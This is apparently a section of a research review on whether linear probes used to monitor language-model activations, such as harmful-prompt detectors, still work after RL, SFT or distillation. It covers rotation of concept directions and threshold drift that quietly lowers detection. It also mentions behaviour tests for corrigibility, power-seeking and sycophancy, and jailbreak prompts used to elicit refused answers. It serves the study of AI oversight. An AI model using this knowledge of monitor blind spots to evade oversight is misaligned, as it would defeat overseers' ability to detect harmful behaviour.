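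In a second model, trained with GRPO to use tools, CKA with the model before RL fell smoothly with depth in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. It was slightly lower for the MLP outputs than for the attention outputs. This pattern can arise because each module receives the deviation from earlier layers and may add its own, so a drop in a module's similarity is not evidence that its weights changed much.

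The details are less consistent. Another comparison of the same model shows similarity dropping sharply to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first few layers, rather than declining smoothly. The drop was about the same for tool prompts and maths prompts, so the second model doesn't repeat the contrast found in the first. Its similarity fell below 0.9 even on prompts from its own training task.

The paper doesn't report update sparsity, so it can't show how the drift relates to the number of changed weights. It also doesn't separate the change each layer introduces from the deviation already present in that layer's input. Zhou and colleagues separated the two for quantised models by running each model's activations through the other model's layers. Applying the same method to a model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the drift starts in a few layers or builds up across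 many.

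## What has been measured inside models trained by reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning affects activations much as rounding does, it should move the residual stream by about 1% of its norm. Researchers have measured this movement in a few models, and most found little. The exception is a small Qwen model in which both the activations and a concept direction moved a long way after an apparently short GRPO run.

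In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both SFT and RLVR and compared the results. The table lists their study and four other relevant ones.

| Study | Starting models | Reinforcement learning | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO without a KL penalty | Which inputs have similar activations |
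| Tsatsos, preliminary check | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights | Public SimpleRL-Zoo models | Activations, safety direction, transferred probe |
| Du and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Mainly GRPO on maths, 600 steps | Activity of sparse autoencoder features |
| Elcock and colleagues | Four instruction-tuned models, 1.7 to 8 billion weights | GRPO on maths or code, 150 or 200 steps | Behaviour, and distance between class means |
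| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B | A public GRPO model trained on school maths | Activations, concept directions, refitted probes |

### Models that barely moved

Only Tsatsos applied an old probe to models trained by reinforcement learning. Tsatsos used four models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Both kinds contain alarming words, such as a safe question about killing a Python process and an unsafe one about killing a person.

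In every model, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998. The distance between them was 0.6% to 1.8% of the activation's size, close to the rough estimate of 1%. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by less than 3°, and the AUC of the transferred probe changed by at most 0.002.

The cosine can stay high despite substantial movement if a few coordinates are very large. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are about 1, the cosine could be 0.9998 even if the smaller coordinates together moved by 31% of their combined size. Tsatsos declines to interpret raw cosines between concept directions for this reason, but doesn't specify whether the preliminary check rescaled the coordinates. The probe result is some evidence against such a shift. In the main experiment, the probes divide each coordinate by its typical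 variation, which keeps the largest ones from dominating. If the preliminary probes did the same, a big shift in the smaller coordinates would probably have changed the AUC, unless it was almost perpendicular to the probe.

Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed so little, and warns against drawing conclusions from them about reinforcement learning in general. The same check could detect larger changes, since it gave cosines of only 0.79 to 0.96 for models trained by SFT on a stronger model's answers. The records of this early run are also incomplete, because Tsatsos did not note which of three SimpleRL versions was used for the 7-billion-parameter model.

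In these particular models, the activations hardly changed and the old probe's AUC held steady, which is mainly what someone who wants to reuse the probe on one of them needs to know. The warning does apply to runs that change a model more. The check doesn't show how many other RL runs change a model this little.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found less change after reinforcement learning, with a neighbourhood similarity to the starting model of 0.94, compared with 0.56 after SFT. This kind of measure shows whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotation of the whole space, so the result is good evidence that reinforcement learning reorganised the activations less, but not that a fixed probe would still work.

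### Changes concentrated in formatting features

Particular concepts could move a lot even if the average movement is small. Du and colleagues looked for such concepts with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They saved the model every 50 steps during a GRPO run, which gave 13 versions including the starting model. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, pooled the activations from all versions and trained a single sparse autoencoder on them, with 12,288 features, of which at most 32 can be active at once. They then passed each version's activations through this autoencoder and measured how much each feature's average activation had changed.

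About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that strengthened were active on arithmetic operators, the markers around mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. Those that weakened were active on connecting text and on the objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues found that similar formatting features strengthened in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, although they trained the largest one with a low-rank adapter instead of changing all its weights.

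The change also grew towards the output. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer. On this evidence, a probe on a middle layer is safer than one near the output. The absolute sizes are harder to interpret, because elsewhere the paper gives a change of 0.47 for a single feature in a GRPO run and doesn't explain the difference in scale.

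"About ten features" may also understate how widespread the change was. Only 71.6% of the features active in either the starting or the final model were active in both, so many features with small average changes must have switched on or off for some prompts.

About 86% of the total strengthening of the formatting features happened in the first 50 steps, while features related to reasoning changed later and more slowly. A probe that responds to formatting could therefore be affected after very little training. In the longer 2,000-step run, the share of answers in the required format rose from 10.8% to 98.3%, much more than the share of correct answers did.

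To test whether the strengthened features caused the change in behaviour, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the starting model's residual stream at layer 27. The table shows the results at the best strength.

| | Starting model | Starting model with steering | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| In the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
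| Correct, ignoring format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

The steered model did about as well as the trained one, with differences within the margins of error. Steering along random directions produced no comparable peak. At twice the steering strength, no answer was both correct and in the required format. This is good evidence that much of the early benefit of reinforcement learning comes from a few directions that the starting model can already use. It fits Venhoff and colleagues' results with hybrid models, although those concerned reasoning steps more than formatting.

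When Du and colleagues put a few worked examples in the starting model's prompt, the resulting changes across features had a correlation of 0.46 with the changes caused by reinforcement learning. The features that weakened most also overlapped strongly. Part of what reinforcement learning does to activations therefore resembles the effect of changing the prompt, and a probe for general use has to work across prompts anyway.

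### Why a fixed dictionary can't show that directions stayed fixed

Fixed-SAE Track holds every feature direction constant so that researchers can follow the same feature through training. If a concept's direction rotates, the method therefore records only changes in how strongly features activate. For example, suppose a concept rotates by 37°, from (1, 0) in the starting model to (0.8, 0.6) in the trained one, and the dictionary has a feature for each coordinate. The method would record one feature falling from 1 to 0.8 and the other rising from 0 to 0.6.

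Twelve of the 13 model versions used to train the dictionary had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so its good performance on the final model doesn't show that a dictionary trained only on the starting model would do as well.

The dictionary also fails to reconstruct 52.1% of the variance in the starting model's activations and 53.9% in the final model's. The small increase suggests that it fits both models about equally well, but a concept could change substantially in the variance it leaves out. The directions found also depend on the dictionary's design. When Du and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries of different designs, the strengthened directions matched across designs with a cosine of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions.

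Measuring activations only at the last prompt token could miss changes that appear as the model writes its answer. Du and colleagues identified a set of features that the trained model relies on for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. As each model wrote its answer, these features stayed active in the trained model but gradually faded in the starting model.

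The feature changes were also only partly consistent between runs, with an average correlation of 0.42 between pairs of runs across four variants of reinforcement learning. GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, overlapped more in the features they weakened than in those they strengthened.

### Safety concepts under SFT and reinforcement learning

Maths training can be expected to change a model's formatting. Elcock and colleagues studied concepts that matter more for monitoring, such as refusal and power-seeking. They trained each of four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on maths or programming with SFT or GRPO, then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and agreement with users' mistaken opinions.

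The table compares the trained models with their starting models on 60 combinations of model and test. A result counts as unchanged if a statistical test shows that it moved by less than 5 percentage points. The remaining results were too uncertain to classify.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Results classified as changed | 18 | 3 |
| Results classified as unchanged | 32 | 47 |

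The three results that changed after RLVR were all from Llama-3.1-8B. That model became better at resisting attempts to get around its refusals and endorsed stereotypes less often, but it made up more information. In most models, behaviour stayed close to its starting point throughout RLVR, whereas changes generally built up during SFT.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of gentler training. SFT used a learning rate two to four times as high as GRPO's and more than twice as many steps, and each combination of model, method and task was run only once. GRPO also had a small KL penalty. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT in two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 points with the strongest one. This supports the view that much of the preservation comes from staying close to the old policy,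 whatever the training method.

For the activations, the researchers chose seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. They recorded the residual stream at the last input token and, for each concept, chose the layer where positive and negative examples were easiest to separate. They then calculated

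ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training.

If the ratio is below 1, the class means have moved closer together. SFT lowered the ratio for several concepts, with significant changes for refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left the distances largely unchanged. The paper gives the RLVR ratios only in a plot, so small changes are hard to compare with those in other studies. For one Qwen model trained by SFT with a KL penalty, it reports a refusal ratio of 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

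The ratio compares the length of the mean difference before and after training, but not its direction. In the six-point example, the mean difference starts as (2, 0). If training moved the positive examples so that it became (0, 2), the ratio would be exactly 1, but the old probe would score every positive example below its matching negative one. When the positive examples moved by (2, 2), the ratio rose to 2.24 and the old probe still worked perfectly. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model represents a concept about as strongly as before, but a fixed probe also needs the direction to stay close to the original. Elcock and colleagues report neither the angles nor how well old probes work after training.

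Changes in the ratios track changes in behaviour, with correlations ranging in size from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. RLVR changed both quantities little, so these correlations probably reflect differences among the SFT models more than any effect of reinforcement learning. In an exception to the pattern, some behaviours moved away from the starting point during SFT and then partly recovered, while the distance between the old and new activations kept growing. A recovery in behaviour is therefore not good evidence that the activations have returned to where they were.

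### A model in which the direction rotated

Some training methods extract a direction for reasoning before reinforcement learning and keep using it throughout, which assumes that the direction stays stable. Nabi tested this assumption by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public model that had undergone GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The study used 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. At each of the 28 layers, Nabi recorded the activation at the last prompt token and computed the difference between the mean activations for maths and trivia.

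The cosine between the mean differences before and after GRPO averaged only 0.45 (about 63°), with a low of 0.17 (80°) around layer 15. For the original and refitted probes, the average was 0.44. Nabi compared mean differences with mean differences and probes with probes, so the ordinary difference between the two kinds of direction can't explain the rotation.

The activations also moved. For the same prompt, the average cosine between the two models' activations was 0.987 after the first layer and 0.489 after the last, which Nabi reports as a drift of 0.51 (1 minus the cosine). If the two activations have the same length, a cosine of 0.489 means that the distance between them is about equal to that length. Tsatsos found distances of less than 2%.

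Despite this, refitted probes separated maths from trivia with an AUC of 1.00 both before and after GRPO. Nabi concludes that the model kept the information but changed the geometry that represents it. The probe result is limited evidence that the model kept the information, because the two groups of prompts use very different words. A simple word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.991 without using the model, so probes should easily recover the distinction from almost any model that represents the words of a prompt.

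Refitted probes can score well even on a model that has learned very little. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* fitted separate directions at many points during the training of an OLMo model. Those directions distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of about 0.9 or more, even near the start of training. Nabi's study scored only refitted probes. Applying the old probe to the new model would have been a more useful test.

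### Which model did the comparison start from?

According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, the developer trained the GRPO model from Qwen3-0.6B, and the card mentions no SFT stage in between. If Nabi compared the GRPO model with that same Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO is the only training that separates the two.

But Nabi describes the starting point as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which could mean either of two models. Qwen3-0.6B has already been trained to answer in a chat format, while Qwen3-0.6B-Base has had only pretraining, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights*. If the starting point was the Base model, the comparison includes all of Qwen's own post-training as well as the GRPO run, so the large rotation would be weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

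There is weak evidence that Nabi meant the chat model. The Hugging Face page for a different model Nabi trained, *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, lists Qwen3-0.6B as the "base model". This shows how Nabi used the term elsewhere but doesn't establish which weights the study loaded.

The first layer gives another reason for caution. A cosine of 0.987 corresponds to a distance of about 16% of the activation's size, after only one layer. In the open OLMo models, the whole RL stage changed the weights by less than half a percent. A 16% change in one layer would require unusually large weight changes, unusually close alignment between those changes and the inputs, or some other difference between the two set-ups. Given the word "custom", Nabi may have run the starting model with slightly different code from the GRPO model, in which case some of the drift could come from the software.

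Running the same code on the GRPO model, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-0.6B-Base would distinguish between most of these explanations. If the GRPO model's activations were close to those of Qwen3-0.6B and far from those of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the rotation would have come mostly from Qwen's post-training. If they were far from both, Nabi's result would be strong evidence that a GRPO run can move a concept direction a long way.

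### Other reasons the results could differ

Longer training might move activations further, but this GRPO run doesn't look long. The last checkpoint is number 180, and accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 56.3% to 60.7% in the developer's measurements. The official figure for the starting model was 59.6%, so the real gain may have been smaller. Du and colleagues trained for 600 steps and found much more limited changes. However, the number of steps means little without the learning rate, which the model card doesn't give. A high rate could move the activations a lot while improving accuracy only slightly.

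The studies found that activations change more in layers nearer the output, but their results differ for the middle layers. Du and colleagues found some of their smallest changes there, whereas the direction Nabi measured rotated most around layer 15. Nabi's drift of 0.51 at the last layer may not be comparable with the values for earlier layers. Tsatsos notes that a widely used software library applies a final normalisation to the last layer's activations before returning them, but takes earlier layers' activations directly from the residual stream. If Nabi used those outputs, the last value describes a rescaled vector, though this wouldn't explain the rotation in the middle layers.

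**Prompt format.** In the main experiment, Tsatsos gave models the plain text of each request, with no chat formatting, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. Nabi put every prompt into a common template and used only the last token. The end of a template is often the same for every prompt and marks where the answer begins, so the activation there may depend heavily on how the model is about to start its answer. Reinforcement learning often changes how models start their answers. Du and colleagues also used the last prompt token and found mostly formatting changes.

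If training changes how the model starts every answer, it could shift all the activations by the same amount. That would lower the cosine between old and new activations without rotating the mean difference, because the shift cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other. The direction rotates only if training shifts activations for maths prompts and trivia prompts differently, which is plausible after training on maths alone. Nabi's direction separates the training task from everything else, so it may be more likely to rotate than a direction for harmful requests.

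Nabi doesn't mention rescaling the coordinates before comparing directions, and a few very large coordinates can dominate a raw cosine. Suppose the positive and negative class means differ by 1 in an ordinary coordinate and by 1 in a coordinate whose values are around 1,000. If the positive mean in the large coordinate falls from 1,001 to 999 while the negative mean stays at 1,000, the mean difference changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1). A 0.2% change in one coordinate of the positive mean therefore rotates the direction by 90°.

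Now suppose the large coordinate typically varies by 100 between prompts and the ordinary one by 1. Dividing each coordinate by its typical variation gives (1, 0.01) before training and (1, −0.01) afterwards, a rotation of only about 1°. Real models show similar instability. In one model family that Tsatsos studied, the raw cosine between the old and new safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used, while the rescaled cosine stayed close to 0.82.

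Nabi's average of 0.45 could therefore be much too low, or somewhat too high. But scaling is a less convincing explanation for the low cosines between the activations themselves. Large coordinates usually keep those cosines high, so they would have to change a lot to produce a value of 0.489.

Nabi also has no control directions, as the paper acknowledges, so the rotation of the maths direction could be specific to it or part of a general change in the activations. A general change would have rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with a capitalised name, just as far.

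Of these explanations, only a different starting model could account for both the drift in every layer and the rotation, so it is the one to check first. Until someone checks it, the study is a good reason to measure each model separately, but weak evidence about what GRPO does by itself.

### Sparsity and old probes on the same models

None of the five studies reports both the share of weights that changed and the performance of an old probe for the same trained models. Tsatsos scored transferred probes but did not count changed weights. Shenfeld and colleagues examined sparsity and activations but did not test probes.

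The argument that probes keep working because updates are sparse therefore combines measurements from different models. The SimpleRL-Zoo models' activations hardly changed, but the study doesn't show whether 60% or 95% of their weights stayed the same. Sparsity would be hard to credit for the stable activations if the figure was 60%, while sparsity and small updates would both remain possible explanations if it was 95%.

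Filling this gap would not require new training, since the SimpleRL-Zoo models and the GRPO model in Nabi's study are public. The comparison would have to account for number format, though. Hugging Face lists the GRPO model's weights as float32, so comparing them directly with a bf16 starting model might show that nearly every weight has changed. Many of those weights could match again after rounding to bf16. Rounding could therefore change the measured sparsity a great deal while barely changing the model or its activations.

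## Whether a fixed probe fails when the direction moves

In the small Qwen model that Nabi studied, the direction separating maths from trivia had rotated by about 63°. A rotation that large seems likely to make a probe fitted before training fail, but Nabi didn't apply the old probe to the new model. The best evidence on how rotation affects a fixed probe comes from models changed mainly by SFT. This evidence can show how much a rotation degrades a probe, but not how far reinforcement learning rotates a direction.

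### What a rotation should cost

Suppose a probe's scores for the negative and positive examples follow two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same standard deviation σ, and the two means are d′σ apart. The number d′ is the class separation. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one has mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

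AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of about 2.09.

Suppose that each class forms a round cloud of activations, with the same spread in every direction, and that the probe points from one class mean to the other. If training rotates the line between the means by an angle θ without changing its length, the distance between the means along the probe is multiplied by cos θ. The spread along the probe stays the same because the clouds are round, so the probe's AUC goes from Φ(d′/√2) to Φ(cos θ · d′/√2). Tsatsos derives this as a reference point and doesn't claim that real activations form round clouds.

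| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUC, starting from 0.93 | AUC, starting from d′ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.93 | 1.000 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.92 | 1.000 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.90 | 1.000 |
| 63° (cosine 0.45) | 45% | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 0.500 |

A moderate rotation does little harm to a fixed probe because the cosine of the angle falls slowly at first. If the classes are far apart, the probe can still work after a much larger rotation. Nabi's refitted probes had an AUC of 1.00, so the maths and trivia prompts may have been far enough apart for the old probe to keep working even after a 63° rotation.

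### Eight successors of four models

For each of four pretrained models, Tsatsos trained a probe to detect unsafe requests and applied it unchanged to two successors. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1. This distillation used SFT but no reinforcement learning. The other was the original developer's chat model. Meta made the Llama chat model with both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so testing the probe on it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

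To test the probes on kinds of prompt they had not seen, Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups of matching safe and unsafe prompts, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. The table gives averages over the eight possible splits. The last column gives the AUC the old probe would have if the clouds were round, calculated by applying the cosine formula to the refitted probe's AUC.

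| Starting model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe, starting model | Old probe, successor | Refitted probe | Formula for old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.932 |
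| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.940 |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the size of the change in AUC.

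Part of the explanation is that the successors represent the distinction more clearly. In all eight cases, a probe refitted on the successor did better than the old probe had done on the starting model. The cosine formula gives the share of this larger separation that the old probe keeps, so it predicts no loss in four of the eight cases and a loss of at most 0.045 in the others. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar gain for probes that detect true statements, which made fewer errors on post-trained OLMo-3 models than on the pretrained ones.

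Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 from starting model to successor. This is good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to XSTest, although the probes were much weaker on this benchmark, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 on the starting models.

To test whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Of these, 35 came from every possible split of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly further than all 35 in three families and less far than all 35 in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to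 have rotated directions in general.

A probe might also keep working because it detects alarming words, which almost any language model has to represent. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the Llama probe's 0.669 was barely better than the best text-only classifier's 0.640. The XSTest results are therefore stronger evidence than the OR-Bench results that a representation of harm itself carried over.

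The small average changes don't rule out larger losses. The statistical intervals for the distilled models include a drop of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because any two splits share most of their training prompts. A probe can also fail on one kind of prompt while its average barely changes. When Tsatsos used a single fixed layer for each family, the Llama probe lost 0.125 AUC on prompts about historical events after distillation. Tsatsos tested only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models and one distillation recipe, and gave the chat models plain text instead of their usual chat format.

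### Movement that a probe can't detect

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refitted probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine formula predicts. This suggests that the formula underestimates how much separation old probes keep, but the estimates come from four model families and have wide margins of error. On the chat models, the old probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

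One explanation is that, in a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, activations can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing a probe's score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the space of these directions the probe-invisible subspace. For several probes, this subspace contains only the directions perpendicular to all of them.

They prove that if the probes on two models can produce the same set of scores on every input, the visible parts of the two activation spaces are related by an invertible linear map, however much the invisible parts differ. The existence of this map is not enough to keep a fixed probe working, because the probe can't apply it. The sign flip in the six-point example is such a map, and it made the old probe fail completely.

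Lee and Kondor also tested what happens when a concept leaves the visible part. They built synthetic activations, trained five probes and transferred other concepts to a second space using only what the five probes could detect. Accuracy was about 0.99 for concepts inside the visible part and about 0.5 (chance) for one outside it. It fell smoothly as they rotated a concept from inside to outside. A rotation therefore lowers accuracy if it moves the concept away from what the probe detects, but not if it only adds something elsewhere.

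A two-dimensional example shows why the angle can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate. The old probe uses only that coordinate. Training then moves the positive examples by 1.15 along the second coordinate. The mean difference rotates by 30°, but the old probe's AUC stays at 0.92. A refitted probe's advantage over the old one depends on how much each class varies along the second coordinate.

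| Standard deviation along second coordinate | Old probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 99% |

The cosine formula is correct only in the middle row, where the clouds are round. In the last row, the classes vary so much along the second coordinate that the new difference hardly helps to separate them. Rescaling the coordinates, as Tsatsos did, evens out the spread across individual coordinates but not along diagonal directions.

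There is an exact formula for clouds of any shape. Let w be the old probe, w\* the best possible probe for the new model, and Σ the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary within the classes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show that the share of separation kept is

wᵀΣw\* / √(wᵀΣw · w\*ᵀΣw\*).

This is a cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If the activations vary equally in all directions, it equals the ordinary cosine between the two probes.

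The weighting makes a large difference in practice. Ying and colleagues tried to predict probes' AUC on datasets they weren't trained on. A weighted cosine, with Σ replaced by the total covariance of the test data, predicted the AUC with an R² above 0.93 in every setting, while the ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. For truth probes, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an R² of 0.98 with the weighted cosine and 0.56 with the ordinary one. It also reports that the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ considerably in the other dimensions with almost no effect on their scores.

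Both studies changed the data and kept the model fixed, so they don't test the measure on a retrained model. The measure also has limited use for deciding whether to keep a probe, because calculating w\* requires labelled examples from the new model, and anyone who has those can measure the old probe's AUC directly.

### Probes that lost accuracy

Fixed probes sometimes fail. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on two small instruction-tuned models, then fine-tuned the models with low-rank adapters. The original probe lost at least 0.05 AUC in 43% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the type of adapter, and its AUC ended below 0.70 in about 14%. Quantising the models without fine-tuning caused a loss of 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons.

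Refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. The information was usually still in the activations, but the old probe no longer detected it.

The risk depended heavily on the concept. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of comparisons, and probes for harmful prompts did so in 36%. Probes trained and tested on XSTest were the most stable, losing that much in only 8%. Tsatsos also used XSTest prompts, which may be an unusually favourable test of whether probes carry over. The studies also differ in that Duan counted six layers equally and used only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer where the classes were easiest to separate and averaged over eight tokens.

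Duan suggests that personal information may lie along directions with little variation, which fine-tuning can displace more easily. This fits the earlier arithmetic for weakly transmitted concepts, but the study doesn't test it. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information from text, which could have changed their representation of it in particular.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found mixed results for probes that predict numbers instead of classes. They asked pretrained Gemma-2 and Yi models for figures that chat models usually refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. They trained probes to predict the answers from the activations on a neutral sentence that only named the country. They then applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with answers obtained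 by jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around refusals).

For many questions, especially about countries, the old probes predicted the chat model's answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. Some old probes did clearly worse, particularly for political figures and invented names, although the newly trained probes often did badly on those too. A poor result from an old probe is hard to interpret, because the chat model may have given different answers from the pretrained model even if its representation had not moved.

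Shrivastava and Holtzman also measured success by correlation at the best layer. Correlation stays the same if every prediction rises by 20 or doubles, so a probe could score as well as before even if all its predictions were wrong.

### Thresholds can fail while AUC stays the same

AUC has the same limitation. If a probe has an AUC of 0.93, its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and the scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the probe catches 41% of harmful prompts. If training then shifts every score by half a standard deviation, the AUC stays at 0.93, but the same threshold flags a different share of both harmless and harmful prompts.

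| Shift in all scores | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 1.0% | 41% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.93 | 0.2% | 23% |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 0.93 | 3.4% | 60% |

A downward shift is more dangerous because the probe misses many more harmful prompts and raises fewer false alarms, so nothing looks wrong. An upward shift raises more false alarms, which anyone reviewing the flagged prompts will soon notice.

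Scores from the probes that Tsatsos transferred shifted upward. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the starting models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. But AUC on the same benchmark fell by at most 0.015.

Shire and Kim found a clear case of the downward kind. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that a frozen probe detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Some attention settings also changed between the versions, so the change in weights may not be the only cause.

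A uniform shift in the scores doesn't fully explain such failures. In 63 comparisons, Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90.5% of comparisons, but in only 73% when they used the change in the mean alone. Updates therefore often stretch or compress the scores as well as shifting them.

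Small losses in AUC can also matter more than they appear to. In Duan's experiments, the median loss of AUC for harmful prompts was only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 points. The bell-curve formula gives almost the same drop, from 48% to 37%, when the AUC falls from 0.946 to 0.922.

The distance activations move is a poor predictor of whether a probe's threshold will hold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a pretrained Mistral model for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. They rescaled each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, which put a typical prompt about 64 units from the average. Training on general instructions moved the average harmless activation by 29 units, but only about 0.04 units along the probe's direction. Training on safety data moved it by 51 units, including about 2 units along the probe's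 direction, towards the harmful side. In the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after training on safety data, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions.

Each of these was a single training run, but the contrast suggests that a probe is most likely to fail when training involves the concept it detects. Maths training would then be less likely than safety training to break a probe's threshold for harmful requests.

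If the ranking is intact, a new threshold can restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which returned the rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. When they replaced the pretrained Mistral model with its chat version, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

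### Which training stages move the probe

Most of the changes described so far happened when a pretrained model became a chat or reasoning model. Later stages seem to matter much less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, at each stage of OLMo-3's training. The cosine between the pretrained model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 in the 7-billion-weight model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-weight model, or angles of about 44° and 34°. Among the SFT, DPO and final RLVR versions, the cosine was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4°.

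The frozen probes that Shire and Kim tested on OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 show the same pattern.

| Training stage | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, pretrained to SFT | 5.87 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo 2, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tülu 3, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
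| Tülu 3, DPO to final (RLVR) | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

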